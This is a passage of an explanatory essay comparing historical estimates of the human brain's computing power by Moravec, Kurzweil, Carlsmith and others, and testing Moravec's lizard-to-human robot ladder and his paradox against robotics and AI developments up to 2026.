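A spike is the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals to others. If handling each spike takes one instruction, the brain needs 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The result is sensitive to rounding. Thirty billion cells in groups of 100 make 3 × 10^8 columns, and because the number of connections grows with the square of that number, using it instead of the rounded 10^8 would raise the answer ninefold. Sandberg nevertheless began his comments by calling Moravec's estimates of brain capacity fairly robust.

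Moravec argued that counting such events does not measure computation, because how much useful work switching does depends on the structure it happens in. In his words, it is "the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". Kurzweil's rock is an extreme example, with a lot of activity but little useful computation.

Others who counted signals arrived at much the same number as Sandberg. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in *Brain limits*, multiplied 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses a second to get 10^16 synapse operations a second. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil gives the brain 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, with 10^14 connections all computing at once, or 200 calculations a second for each connection. The two totals are close only because Merkle assumed ten times as many connections as Kurzweil but a twentieth of the rate for each, and these differences nearly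 cancel out.

### Kurzweil's estimates of 2005

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil switched from counting connections to scaling up from parts of the brain that researchers had already imitated on a computer. One was the retina, from which Moravec had estimated 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

His next example was hearing. Lloyd Watts and colleagues had built software that imitates several stages of human auditory processing. One of its tasks is to work out where a sound comes from, partly by measuring the tiny difference in when the sound reaches each ear. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10^11 cps. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by a thousand and again got 10^14.

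The words "at least" mean that a thousand is the largest multiplier these numbers allow, and a larger share of neurons would lower the estimate. But if the same regions do other things besides locating sounds, 10^11 cps understates their computing power and the estimate should rise. Kurzweil gives no way to tell which error is larger.

For the cerebellum he used a simulation by Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and colleagues at the University of Texas, with more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses. The researchers tested it on a standard learning experiment in which people repeatedly hear a tone together with a puff of air on the eyelid. Within one or two hundred trials, people learn to close the eye at the tone alone, and they unlearn this if the tone keeps coming without the puff. After some tuning, the simulation matched the results from people and animals reasonably well. Removing parts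 of it had effects similar to those of real damage in rabbits.

The simulation needed about 10^8 cps, or 10^4 for each neuron, which Kurzweil multiplies by 10^11 neurons to get 10^15 cps for the brain. But the simulated neurons had only about 30 synapses each, whereas he assumes about a thousand for a typical neuron in the brain. Scaling by synapses instead gives some 330 cps for each of the brain's 10^14 connections, or about 3 × 10^16 cps in total. This is thirty times his result and more than the figure he finally adopted.

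Kurzweil notes that these estimates lie close together, between 10^14 and 10^15 cps. However, they are not very independent, because each is extrapolated from a region that handles sensation or movement, on the assumption that the rest of the brain does a similar amount of computing per gram or per neuron. If planning or language works differently, the estimates could all be wrong in the same direction. Kurzweil allowed for the early state of the research by adopting 10^16 cps, which is ten to a hundred times higher than these estimates.

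He also worked out what it would take to simulate the cells themselves:

- 10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each = 10^14 connections
- one signal per connection every 5 milliseconds = about 10^16 signals a second
- 10^16 signals × 10^3 calculations each = 10^19 cps

The thousand calculations per signal account for the complicated interactions inside a neuron's branches. Kurzweil calls 10^19 an upper bound and says only someone copying a particular person's memories and personality might need it. Functional simulation, which reproduces what a brain region achieves without copying its cells, would be enough for human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence.

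### How Kurzweil's figure changed

Kurzweil's estimates of 2 × 10^16, from around the time of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and 10^16, from 2005, are close but do not confirm each other, because they measure different things. The older estimate counts the brain's signals and allows one calculation for each. In 2005 Kurzweil counted roughly the same number of signals but allowed a thousand calculations for each, so his old method would have given 10^19. His main estimate halved instead because he had switched, for good reasons, from estimating the computation needed to follow the brain's signals to estimating the computation needed to get the same results.

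Kurzweil later gave a lower figure in *About The Author*, a question-and-answer text on the website for *How to Create a Mind* (2012). He says that the 2005 book derived approximately 10^14 cps and used a range up to 10^16 to be conservative. He thus describes 10^16, the working figure in 2005, as the top of a range. He reports deriving 10^14 again from newer neuroscience and from his theory that the neocortex, the part of the brain he believes does the thinking, consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers.

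*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) reportedly keeps the lower estimate. The review *Will our children become cyborgs?* gives it as 10^14, down from 10^16. According to the review, Kurzweil argues that if 10^14 proves too low, computers will soon afterwards be able to simulate protein activity in every neuron. A hundredfold cut equals between six and seven doublings of price-performance, so it gives his forecasts several years' leeway.

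In a Science Friday interview, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he put the requirement at "about a trillion calculations per second", or 10^12, a hundred times lower again. This is probably a slip of the tongue or an error in the transcript, which carries a warning about possible errors. In the same answer, Kurzweil says that one dollar now buys 135 billion calculations per second. At that price, a trillion would cost between $7 and $8, so he would have had little reason to wait until 2029 for it.

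### What a computer has to match

These estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, partly because people mean different things by a computer equivalent to a brain. They may mean one that does what the brain does, using the most efficient program, or one that reproduces the activity of the brain's cells. They may also mean one that matches the most computation a brain could physically perform, which sets an upper limit on the other two.

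Moravec's estimate belongs to the efficient-program group because it is for programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He says that 1,000 instructions a second are probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. Kurzweil defends the efficient-program approach by comparing the brain to the pancreas. Engineers were testing implants that measure blood sugar and release insulin as the pancreas does, and they had no reason to simulate each of its cells. He also states a general "equivalence principle" that if two methods give the same result, only the smaller amount of computation counts.

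The comparison with the pancreas works because doctors know what the pancreas does for blood sugar and can check whether an implant does the same. Nobody has a comparable description of what most of the brain does. Carlsmith gives this as a reason for caution even about the visual cortex, which researchers have studied closely. Under the equivalence principle, the computation needed to match the brain also falls whenever someone writes a more efficient program. It depends on the hardware too, since Moravec observed that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of one designed for a particular task. A functional estimate is therefore partly a guess about how efficient future programs and chips will be.

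Simulating cells would avoid the need to understand what they are for, but it requires a choice about how much detail to include. Including a neuron's chemistry quickly increases the computing power needed. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) lists possible levels of detail, including a network of simple spiking neurons, at about 10^18 FLOP/s, and a model of the electrical behaviour inside each cell, at about 10^22. Kurzweil's 10^19 lies between these, so it is an upper bound only if his level of detail is enough. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of the 2024 book, asks whether replicating the connections between neurons would be enough or whether a simulation would also need the interactions of their molecules, which is much harder.

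The brain's energy use can give an upper bound on its computing power. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not consider this method conclusive, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than a bound calculated this way.

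Kurzweil's own physical limit is far higher, at 10^42 cps. This is the theoretical capacity of the brain's atoms, the same figure he gives for his rock, and he calculates that the brain uses only 10^-26 of it. His limit is about 10^20 times the other because he imagines the atoms reorganised into a computer that erases almost nothing and so needs almost no energy. It applies to an ideal machine made from a brain's worth of matter, so it can't be used to estimate how much computing power human thinking requires.

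Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and relied most on estimates that start from the brain's mechanisms, such as spikes and synapses, but include only as much detail as the brain's tasks seem to need. He finds a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, which includes both Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and puts the chance that they require more than 10^21 at under 10%.

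Carlsmith warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. He also notes that it is easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that a computer really needs that much. So all the estimates here, including his 10^15, are better evidence of how much computation would be enough than of the minimum needed. He explicitly does not offer 10^15 as the one number that is equivalent to a brain.

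### Memory and communication

Similar problems affect memory, for which Moravec hoped to use the same number. He assigned one byte to each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which gives 100 million megabytes. This figure is based on parts of cells, whereas his estimate of 100 million MIPS is for efficient programs that do not model individual cells. His ratio of one megabyte per MIPS therefore compares memory at one level of description with speed at another.

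Kurzweil estimated functional memory separately from the memory needed to represent individual connections, and got a very different ratio of memory to speed. He based the functional estimate on experts, who seem to master about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge in their field. A chess master knows about that many board positions, and Shakespeare used close to 100,000 word meanings. Kurzweil assumed that such expertise is 1% of what a person knows and that each chunk takes a million bits, which gave 10^13 bits, or a little over a million megabytes. His estimate from individual connections was 10^18 bits, a hundred thousand times more. By 2012 he had lowered the functional estimate to about 20 billion bytes, roughly a sixtieth of the earlier figure. Because the ratio of memory to speed varies so much, the two need separate estimates.

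A computer with enough processing speed and memory can still spend most of its time waiting for data. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that communication is a plausible bottleneck for the brain, as it often is for large computers. Doubling the number of processors more than doubles the number of links needed for them all to exchange data quickly. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich had to regenerate the anatomy in his very large brain simulation at every time step because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights.

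The table converts the main estimates of speed to operations per second, ignoring the differences between instructions, calculations and FLOP.

| Operations per second | Whose estimate | Method | What the computer has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up by neurons | Function |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | Function |
| 10^13 to 10^14 | Foresight Institute | Moravec's figure as the upper end | Function |
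| 10^16 | Sandberg, 1998 | Spikes between columns, one instruction each | Cell activity, much simplified |
| 10^16 | Merkle | Impulses at synapses | Cell activity, much simplified |
| 2 × 10^16 | Kurzweil, about 2000 | Connections × 200 a second | Cell activity, much simplified |
| 10^14 | Kurzweil, 2005 | Watts's hearing model, scaled up by neurons | Function |
| 10^15 | Kurzweil, 2005 | Cerebellum simulation, scaled up by neurons | Function, estimated from simulated cells |
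| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | His functional estimates, raised for caution | Function |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil, 2005 | Signals × 1,000 calculations each | Cell activity in detail |
| 10^18 to 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simple spiking neurons up to electrical detail inside cells | Cell activity at two levels of detail |
| 10^14 | Kurzweil, 2012 | Newer neuroscience and his pattern-recogniser theory | Function |
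| 10^13 to 10^17 | Carlsmith, 2020 | Brain mechanisms, in as much detail as tasks need | Function |
| 10^14 | Kurzweil, 2024, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* | Not given in the review | Function |
| About 7 × 10^21 | Landauer's principle | 20 watts ÷ minimum energy per erased bit | Physical limit on the brain's energy supply |
| 10^42 | Kurzweil, 2005 | State changes of the brain's atoms | Physical limit on the brain's matter |

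## Moravec's ladder of robots from lizard to human

Moravec equated a gram of nerve tissue with about 50,000 MIPS of computing power. This let him estimate the computing power of any animal's brain, and so suggest which animal a robot with a given computer should resemble. He used these estimates to predict four generations of robots, which would be about as capable as lizards, then mice, then monkeys and finally people.

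### Tortoises, slugs and guppies

Moravec rated a housefly at about 100 MIPS and a guppy, whose brain is the size of a pinhead, at about 1,000. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he also compares earlier robots with simpler creatures. Around 1950, the psychologist William Grey Walter built eight electronic "tortoises" that moved around a lighted hutch until their batteries ran low, then entered it to recharge. Moravec likens them to bacteria. The Hopkins Beast, a robot of the early 1960s, patrolled corridors and plugged itself into wall sockets. Moravec thought its behaviour was about as complex as that of a Paramecium, a single-celled organism that hunts bacteria. He likens the Stanford Cart's five-hour trip across a room to the behaviour of a slug. By the early 1990s, robots with 10 MIPS could map corridors as they went, and Moravec compared them to middling insects or the tiniest fish.

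The tortoises had no computer, so Moravec must have been comparing their behaviour with that of bacteria. But he called his own robots of 2000 guppylike on the basis of their computing power, which was 1,000 MIPS. These robots could build dense three-dimensional maps of a room, but nobody had checked whether that is as hard as what a guppy does, such as finding food, courting and avoiding bigger fish.

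### Four generations of universal robot

All four generations are "universal robots", machines that people can program for many physical jobs, much as they program a computer for many kinds of information processing. The ratings below come from *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. The dates come from NOVA's October 1997 interview *Hans Moravec*, in which he allows about a decade per generation.

| Rating | Animal | What the robot adds | Expected |
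|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Fixed programs for almost any simple chore | 2010 |
| 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learning from reward and punishment | 2020 |
| 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearsing tasks in a simulated world | 2030 |
| 100 million MIPS | Human | Abstract reasoning | 2040 |

*The Universal Robot* (1991), which presents an earlier version of the ladder, illustrates the difference between the generations with a robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef in a kitchen. A lizardlike robot never learns to avoid this, because it can handle only what its programmers foresaw. Its owner has to find it somewhere else to work or ask the software company for a fix.

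The mouselike robot's program has alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and gives each a number for how desirable it is. Separate programs, which Moravec calls conditioning modules, detect good events (a job finished quickly, a full battery) and bad ones (a collision), then raise or lower the numbers of the choices that led to them. If using one hand causes enough collisions, the robot switches to the other. Its owner could also train it like a dog, by saying "good" and "bad".

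A monkeylike robot practises first in a simulation of the kitchen. When its elbow hits a cabinet there, the same numbers change, and the real cooking goes well the first time. The simulator has to model how objects behave, such as how hard to grip an egg or a knife, and how people behave, so that the robot can tell when its owner is tired or upset. Moravec expected thousands of programmers to work on the simulator. He thought it would give the robot a kind of consciousness, since someone could ask why there were candles on the table and the robot could answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners and it likes to please its owner.

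But this robot is very literal, and would have to work out separately that a glass, a jar and a pitcher all spill when turned upside down. The humanlike robot could infer that any open container of liquid will spill when overturned, because it has a powerful reasoning program attached to the simulator. Moravec modeled this on a 1959 geometry program by the IBM researcher Herbert Gelernter. That program checked ideas against diagrams before it tried to prove them, and the robot would similarly check its ideas against its simulated world.

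The ratings and the abilities come from separate arguments, and there's no obvious reason why each ability should need the computing power in its row. Learning from reward is an example. Moravec mentions a checkers program by Arthur Samuel that adjusted its own scoring numbers on an IBM 704, a 1950s computer with less than 1 MIPS. A kitchen robot needs far more power than that to see the cabinet and move its arm, but changing a few numbers when it hits something adds very little to the power it needs.

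The dates don't follow directly from the ratings either. The power needed rises 20,000-fold from lizard to human, which is a little over 14 doublings. Moravec believed that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every year by then, so if hardware were the only limit, robots would have gone from lizard to human in about 14 years, yet he allowed thirty. The extra years could have been for writing the programs, but he doesn't give this as the reason. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, the preface to *Robot*, he attributes the even spacing of the dates to steadily rising computer power.

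### Retracing evolution

Moravec expected robots to become more capable in this order because animals had. As in his reply to Duch, he thought engineers could retrace the small, useful steps by which evolution had built brains, and could study animals when they got stuck.

Moravec estimated how fast computers were retracing the evolution of nervous systems by comparing the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems with the number of bits in the memories of large computers. Wormlike animals had a few hundred neurons more than 570 million years ago, and the first electromechanical computers had a few hundred bits around 1940. Early fish had perhaps 100,000 neurons 470 million years ago, and computers had 100,000 bits by 1955. Humans have about 100 billion neurons, and Moravec expected 100 billion bits to be standard by about 2005. Computers would then have covered in 65 years what took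 animals 570 million, a rate about nine million times faster, which Moravec rounded to ten million.

Matching bits to neurons shows how fast engineers added memory, but a computer with 100 billion bits may be no cleverer than one with a million. Moravec admits that matching them one to one is arbitrary, although a different match would leave the ratio of speeds unchanged. To predict anything about robots, he needs to assume that evolutionary time roughly indicates engineering difficulty, as he does in *Robots, After All*. He estimates there that robots took about 20 years to cover the 200 million years of evolution between the first nervous systems and the guppy. Another 350 million years separate the guppy from us, so robots would need about 35 more years, which gives 2038.

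The preface to *Robot* gives the time evolution took over each step of the ladder. Dividing by ten million produces a timetable quite unlike the one Moravec published:

| Step | Evolution took | Years at ten million times the speed | Date, starting in 1998 | Moravec's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny early vertebrate ancestors to lizard | 300 million years | 30 | 2028 | 2010 |
| Lizard to mouse | 150 million years | 15 | 2043 | 2020 |
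| Mouse to monkey | 70 million years | 7 | 2050 | 2030 |
| Monkey to human | 50 million years | 5 | 2055 | 2040 |

Moravec noticed the mismatch and wrote that his schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run", but he kept the equal ten-year steps. 2028 now looks like a much better guess than 2010 for the lizard-level robot.

The comparison with evolution also has a commercial weakness. Moravec needed every step to pay for the next, as every animal in our ancestry had to survive, but a small step can keep a species alive without making a product that anyone will buy. He notes himself that insects routinely take lethal risks, and the ones that die are replaced. Customers, however, rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves into a corner or fell down the stairs, and he concluded that a robot had to work for at least six months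 between mistakes. Several American companies of the 1980s sold service robots for $50,000 or more, but none sold more than a few dozen a decade, and all of them gradually went out of business.

One home robot that did sell was the Roomba, a small vacuum cleaner that cost about $200 in 2003. Moravec had expected robot vacuum cleaners to map the home and to lead to machines with dusting and scrubbing arms, then to universal robots. In the 2008 version of Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he describes the Roomba as a simple machine that moves at random and gets trapped in clutter. It sold because it was cheap, so its success gave its makers little reason to build a robot with the intelligence of a lizard.

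Ege Erdil (2024), then at the research group Epoch AI, gives another reason to doubt that evolutionary time measures the engineers' task in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. He points out that the human genome is far too small to specify the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Evolution must have found the brain's general layout, its ways of learning and some basic instincts, while each animal learned the rest during its life. In that case, the hundreds of millions of years of evolution measure at most how hard it was to find the design. Engineers who copied the design would still have to give the robot a lifetime of experience.

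### Does a lizard's power give a lizard's behaviour?

When Moravec rates an animal, he means that a computer of that power could imitate it with the right program. His ladder depends on a stronger claim, that robots with an animal's computing power will soon behave about as capably as the animal. His own examples show that power and behaviour are only loosely connected. Two machines with less power than his rating for a housefly did things no fly can do, though neither could land on a moving animal as a fly can. EQP proved its theorem at 50 MIPS, half the housefly's rating. In October 1995 the self-driving van Navlab V crossed the United States with a 25-MIPS laptop, steering itself more than 95% of the time.

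The best test came in 2008, when Moravec's company Seegrid was selling "tuggers", which pull loads around warehouses and factories. After a person walks a tugger through a route once, it drives the route by itself, comparing its camera images with a stored three-dimensional map. Moravec reports that the system handled changes in lighting and moved objects very well. The tuggers had about 5,000 MIPS, which he had once thought would be enough for a lizardlike robot to do almost any simple chore, but they did only one. The rest of the universal robot, including its arms and the programs to use them, didn't exist.

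Moravec responded to such gaps partly by raising the ratings.

| Version | Lizardlike robot | Expected | Humanlike robot | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Universal Robot*, 1991 | 1,000 MIPS | 2000–2010 | 10 million MIPS | 2030–2040 |
| Moravec, 1997–2000 | 5,000 MIPS | 2010 | 100 million MIPS | 2040 |
| *Robots, After All*, 2003 | 10,000 MIPS | 2020 | 300 million MIPS | By about 2053 |
| Scientific American, 2008 | 20,000 MIPS | 2010 | 100 million MIPS | 2040 |

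Moravec's rating of the lizard's computing power rose twentyfold in 17 years, partly because his 1991 estimate for the human brain was ten times lower. But between 2000 and 2008 the lizard went from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS, while the mouse, the monkey and the human had the same ratings in both years. The guppy's figures are odder. Moravec gave it a brain of 0.01 grams and about 1,000 MIPS in 2003, then 0.1 grams and 10,000 MIPS in 2008, yet both times he called it roughly the equal of an ordinary personal computer. He gives no reason for the changes. He seems to have fitted the animals to the robots, so that when a machine with a lizard's power failed to act like a lizard, he concluded that lizards must have more power.

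The 2010 date in the 2008 article is probably left over from the original 1999 version. Moravec's hardware forecast for this first generation was right and even a little cautious, since by 2008 a $1,099 laptop reached 10,000 MIPS, twice what he had once asked for. But robots able to do almost any simple chore did not arrive by 2010, so his forecast of what robots would do with the hardware was wrong.

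### The robots of 2026

Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion operations a second for Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that it released in 2025. That is about 2 billion MIPS, or twenty times Moravec's rating for a human.

The number format makes this comparison too generous. Nvidia's figure is for four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, whereas Moravec's typical instruction adds two ten-digit numbers. The figure also counts operations that the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero, and leaving those out halves it. Multiplying 32-bit numbers takes very roughly 64 times as much circuitry as multiplying four-bit ones, so a harsh conversion would also divide by 64, leaving about 16 million MIPS, still three times the monkey's rating. However, the chip reaches such speeds only on the arithmetic of neural networks, much as Deep Blue reached 3 million MIPS only at chess.

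Jetson Thor ranks lower by memory than by speed. Its 128 gigabytes, or 128,000 megabytes, put it slightly above a mouse at Moravec's ratio of one megabyte per MIPS. By speed, it has reached the level of a monkey or a human.

Robots' abilities are harder to place on Moravec's ladder than their hardware. The robot maker Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 homes that were new to them, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The tasks included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole task. When the model was trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, it completed 9%. The robots did better because they had learned from records of what people do, which a MIPS rating doesn't measure, and probably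 not because of a faster chip.

These robots fall far short of Moravec's standard of six months between mistakes. At a success rate of 56%, a robot doing three chores a day would fail more than once a day. It would need to succeed about 99.9% of the time to have an even chance of working six months without a failure.

Companies have begun selling household robots. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, describes a $1,688 robot from the San Francisco startup Nori, but adds that companies had only just begun to take pre-orders for machines that do laundry and tidy up. Nori planned to build 100 robots in its second batch, whereas Moravec imagined a hundred million customers for robot vacuum cleaners alone. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reports that another San Francisco company is offering home cleaning by humanoids. The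 Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) suggests that the home may be their first destination. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) treats laundry as the real test. To fold a crumpled sheet, a robot must find its corners, a skill it doesn't need for running or boxing.

Robots like Figure's are hard to place on Moravec's ladder. They are less dependable than his lizardlike robot, which was supposed to do almost any simple chore reliably within the limits of its program. But they learn from examples and fold towels in houses they have never seen, which he would have expected only of mouselike or monkeylike machines. The ladder is based on the assumption that a robot masters one animal's skills before it starts on the next, but these robots have started on the later skills without mastering the lizard's.

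In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that if his assumption about computing power was mistaken, people would someday find particular skills that robots could not acquire even with the power of a whole brain. Dexterity with unfamiliar objects is now a candidate. His defenders can reasonably answer that robots have had this much computing power on board for only a year or two, and that AI programs also took a few years to use their new power after the big freeze. The first serious home trials came soon after the chips that supply this power, which fits the claim that hardware sets the pace quite well, though it doesn't make the ladder's early dates right.

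### Theorems before towels

Abstract reasoning comes last on Moravec's ladder. But by late 2026, AI systems had proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, while robots still struggled with bedding. Formal reasoning is easier for AI than seeing and moving, which people do effortlessly. This observation is called Moravec's paradox, and Moravec had been making it since the 1970s. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he wrote that the hardest tasks to automate were those that people do most naturally. He told IT World Canada that vacuuming a rug is much harder for a computer than proving theorems, and seems easier only because people are the ones doing it.

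Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors' lives depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things extremely well. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are not very good at it, though we had nothing better to compare ourselves with until computers came along.

In his 1998 paper, Moravec describes a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and the high peaks include locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. He compares computing power to a flood slowly covering the land. The flood had covered the lowlands by the 1950s and reached the foothills by the 1990s, and at that rate it would cover the peaks within another half century.

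In Moravec's landscape, machines master theorem proving long before hand-eye coordination, but on his ladder reasoning comes after it. He reconciles the two by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. A program can handle symbols in a narrow domain early on because people do the hard part, translating the world into symbols and the answers back into action. His example is a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. On the ladder, a robot must reason about the physical world without that help, which requires the simulator. In the 1991 version, he expected the rest of the AI industry to keep improving reasoning programs in the meantime, until they were "quite superhuman" and someone joined one to a robot.

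This part of his account has held up very well. Moravec expected superhuman reasoning programs before robots with human dexterity, and theorem proving suits programs because it requires no physical dexterity. In December 2024, Erdil similarly forecast that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, as well as software engineering, before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

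Erdil doesn't fully accept Moravec's explanation, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He suggests that a skill is hard to automate when it is old and being better at it brought large evolutionary advantages. He argues that communicating well brought little advantage when the rest of the species was bad at it. He adds that people misjudge how hard a skill is because they look at how much individuals differ. Mathematics looks hard because the best mathematicians are far better than the average person, while picking up a cup looks easy because nearly everyone can do it. Evolution may have brought us all close to the same high standard at picking them up.

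Another problem with the landscape is that its single water level, computing power, determines which skills machines acquire. By Erdil's estimate, the leading AI systems of 2024 already used more computation than a human brain, both in training and when running. If computing power were all that mattered, the peaks should have started to flood by then. Erdil infers that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks, and that large amounts of data can sometimes make up for worse algorithms. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online for AI to learn from, but there is no comparable archive of hands folding towels, which is presumably why Figure collected its own data.

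Moravec's account of everyday reasoning has held up less well. He thought that common sense would have to come from robots and their simulators, because a reasoning program loaded with facts about daily life would be overwhelmed by the number of ways to combine them. Chatbots instead learned from text, without handling physical objects. Current ones can correctly answer whether a broken bicycle needs an antibiotic and whether an open jar will spill if someone turns it over. Moravec also told NOVA that social interaction was one of the two skills robots would probably match last. Chatbots already converse fluently with people, which covers at least the written part of that skill.

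In Moravec's defence, the text AI learned from was already grounded in the world, because the people who wrote it had physical experience, such as spilling things. The machines' reasoning is second-hand in that sense, but they could still acquire a good deal of common sense without first acquiring the skills of a lizard, a mouse or a monkey. Moravec had said that engineers could peek at the "back of the book", meaning the nerves and behaviour of animals and people. He expected this to help robots climb from one rung to the next. Instead, AI reached the reasoning at the top of the ladder by copying what people had written, while robots still had trouble with the chores at the bottom.

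## From a brain estimate to a date

The dates on Moravec's ladder, like all of Kurzweil's, depend on when a certain amount of computing power becomes cheap. A forecaster therefore has to choose a price people would pay for the machine, as well as a brain estimate and a doubling time.

Moravec's figures from 1999 show how the three fit together. In Scientific American, he mentioned Apple's new iBook laptop, which cost $1,600 and ran at just over 500 MIPS, or about 310 MIPS for every $1,000. His estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, is some 320,000 times higher. Covering that gap takes a little over 18 doublings, so a $1,000 brain would arrive at very different times depending on the doubling time:

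- 12 months: about 2018
- 18 months: about 2027
- 24 months: about 2036

According to Moravec, computer power doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. He saw hints of still faster growth in his graph, but he forecast the $1,000 brain for the 2020s, which allows for some slowdown. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he likewise allowed "two or three decades" to close a millionfold gap, which would take two decades if power doubled every year.

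### Why $1,000?

In 1998 Moravec expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough to match the human brain within a decade. But he didn't expect AI researchers to get them, because physicists needed them for simulations that cheaper machines couldn't run. In the peer commentary, he added that chess programmers had used Cray and Control Data machines only while the manufacturers tested them before shipping them to weapons laboratories. Even the national weather service had to use cheaper computers.

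Moravec reasoned that a humanlike machine has to be cheaper than the person it replaces, and gave $1,000 as an example of a low enough price. He gave no calculation for this figure, and his own numbers suggest a higher one. In his model of the AI workforce, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, so a $100,000 machine that did the same work would pay for itself in about a year. Raising the threshold from $1,000 to $100,000 shortens the wait by six to seven doublings, or nearly seven years at the rate he observed in the late 1990s.

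Comparing one machine with one person also leaves out the fact that programs can be copied. In the same paper, Moravec imagined robot makers training their programs on supercomputers with perhaps a thousand times the power of a robot's own computer, then copying the results into many robots. A company that could sell a million copies would have a strong reason to devote a $20 million machine to one artificial human. The $1,000 threshold therefore seems a better guide to when humanlike machines might become common than to when the first one might appear.

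Moravec was right about access to supercomputers in robotics, at least for a while. In his 2004 retrospective, he reported that several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second, his 1988 estimate for the brain, but that none was available for robotics. His company's vehicles were running on about a billion operations a second.

### Moravec's hardware dates

The retrospective also lists Moravec's earlier forecasts. The first, written up in 1974, used a figure of 10^12 operations a second, which came from a rough comparison between switching in the brain and in computer circuits. A transistor had cost $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970, so prices were halving about every 18 months. Intel had begun to put a whole computer on a chip, and Moravec thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo Moon landings could link a million of these chips for a few billion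 dollars.

| Forecast made | Operations per second | Machine | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, built by an Apollo-scale project | Within about ten years | Nobody started the project |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer, given the effort spent in weapons laboratories | In about 20 years | ASCI Red, 1997 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Virginia Tech's cluster, by 2004 |
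| 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 | Graphics cards, by 2017 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 | Close by 2025, depending on the number format |

The second forecast was very accurate. ASCI Red, the first supercomputer to pass 10^12 operations a second on the standard benchmark, belonged to Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. But by then Moravec had raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain.

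The third row comes from *Mind Children* and is missing from the retrospective. Moravec wrote there that, if the rate of improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would do 10^13 operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do the same by 2030. To fall from $10 million to $1,000 in 20 years, the price would have to halve about every 18 months. At that rate, a $10,000 machine would arrive around 2025, in the middle of the range Moravec remembered in 2004, so the two accounts are consistent.

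Moravec's 2010 date in *Mind Children* is for hardware, and the book puts human equivalence about forty years away, in 2028. Later writers often cite 2010 as his date for human-level AI. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) retells an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 and the hardware arrived in 2008. The hardware actually arrived earlier. Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million, little more than half the price Moravec had allowed, and by 2004 they had passed 10^13 operations a second on a benchmark.

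Moravec's brain estimate rose tenfold between the two books, but his date for a $1,000 machine stayed at about 2030. New data from the 1990s showed that computing was getting cheaper faster than he had assumed, which roughly offset the higher estimate. The agreement between the two dates is a coincidence and shouldn't make anyone more confident in the prediction.

### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

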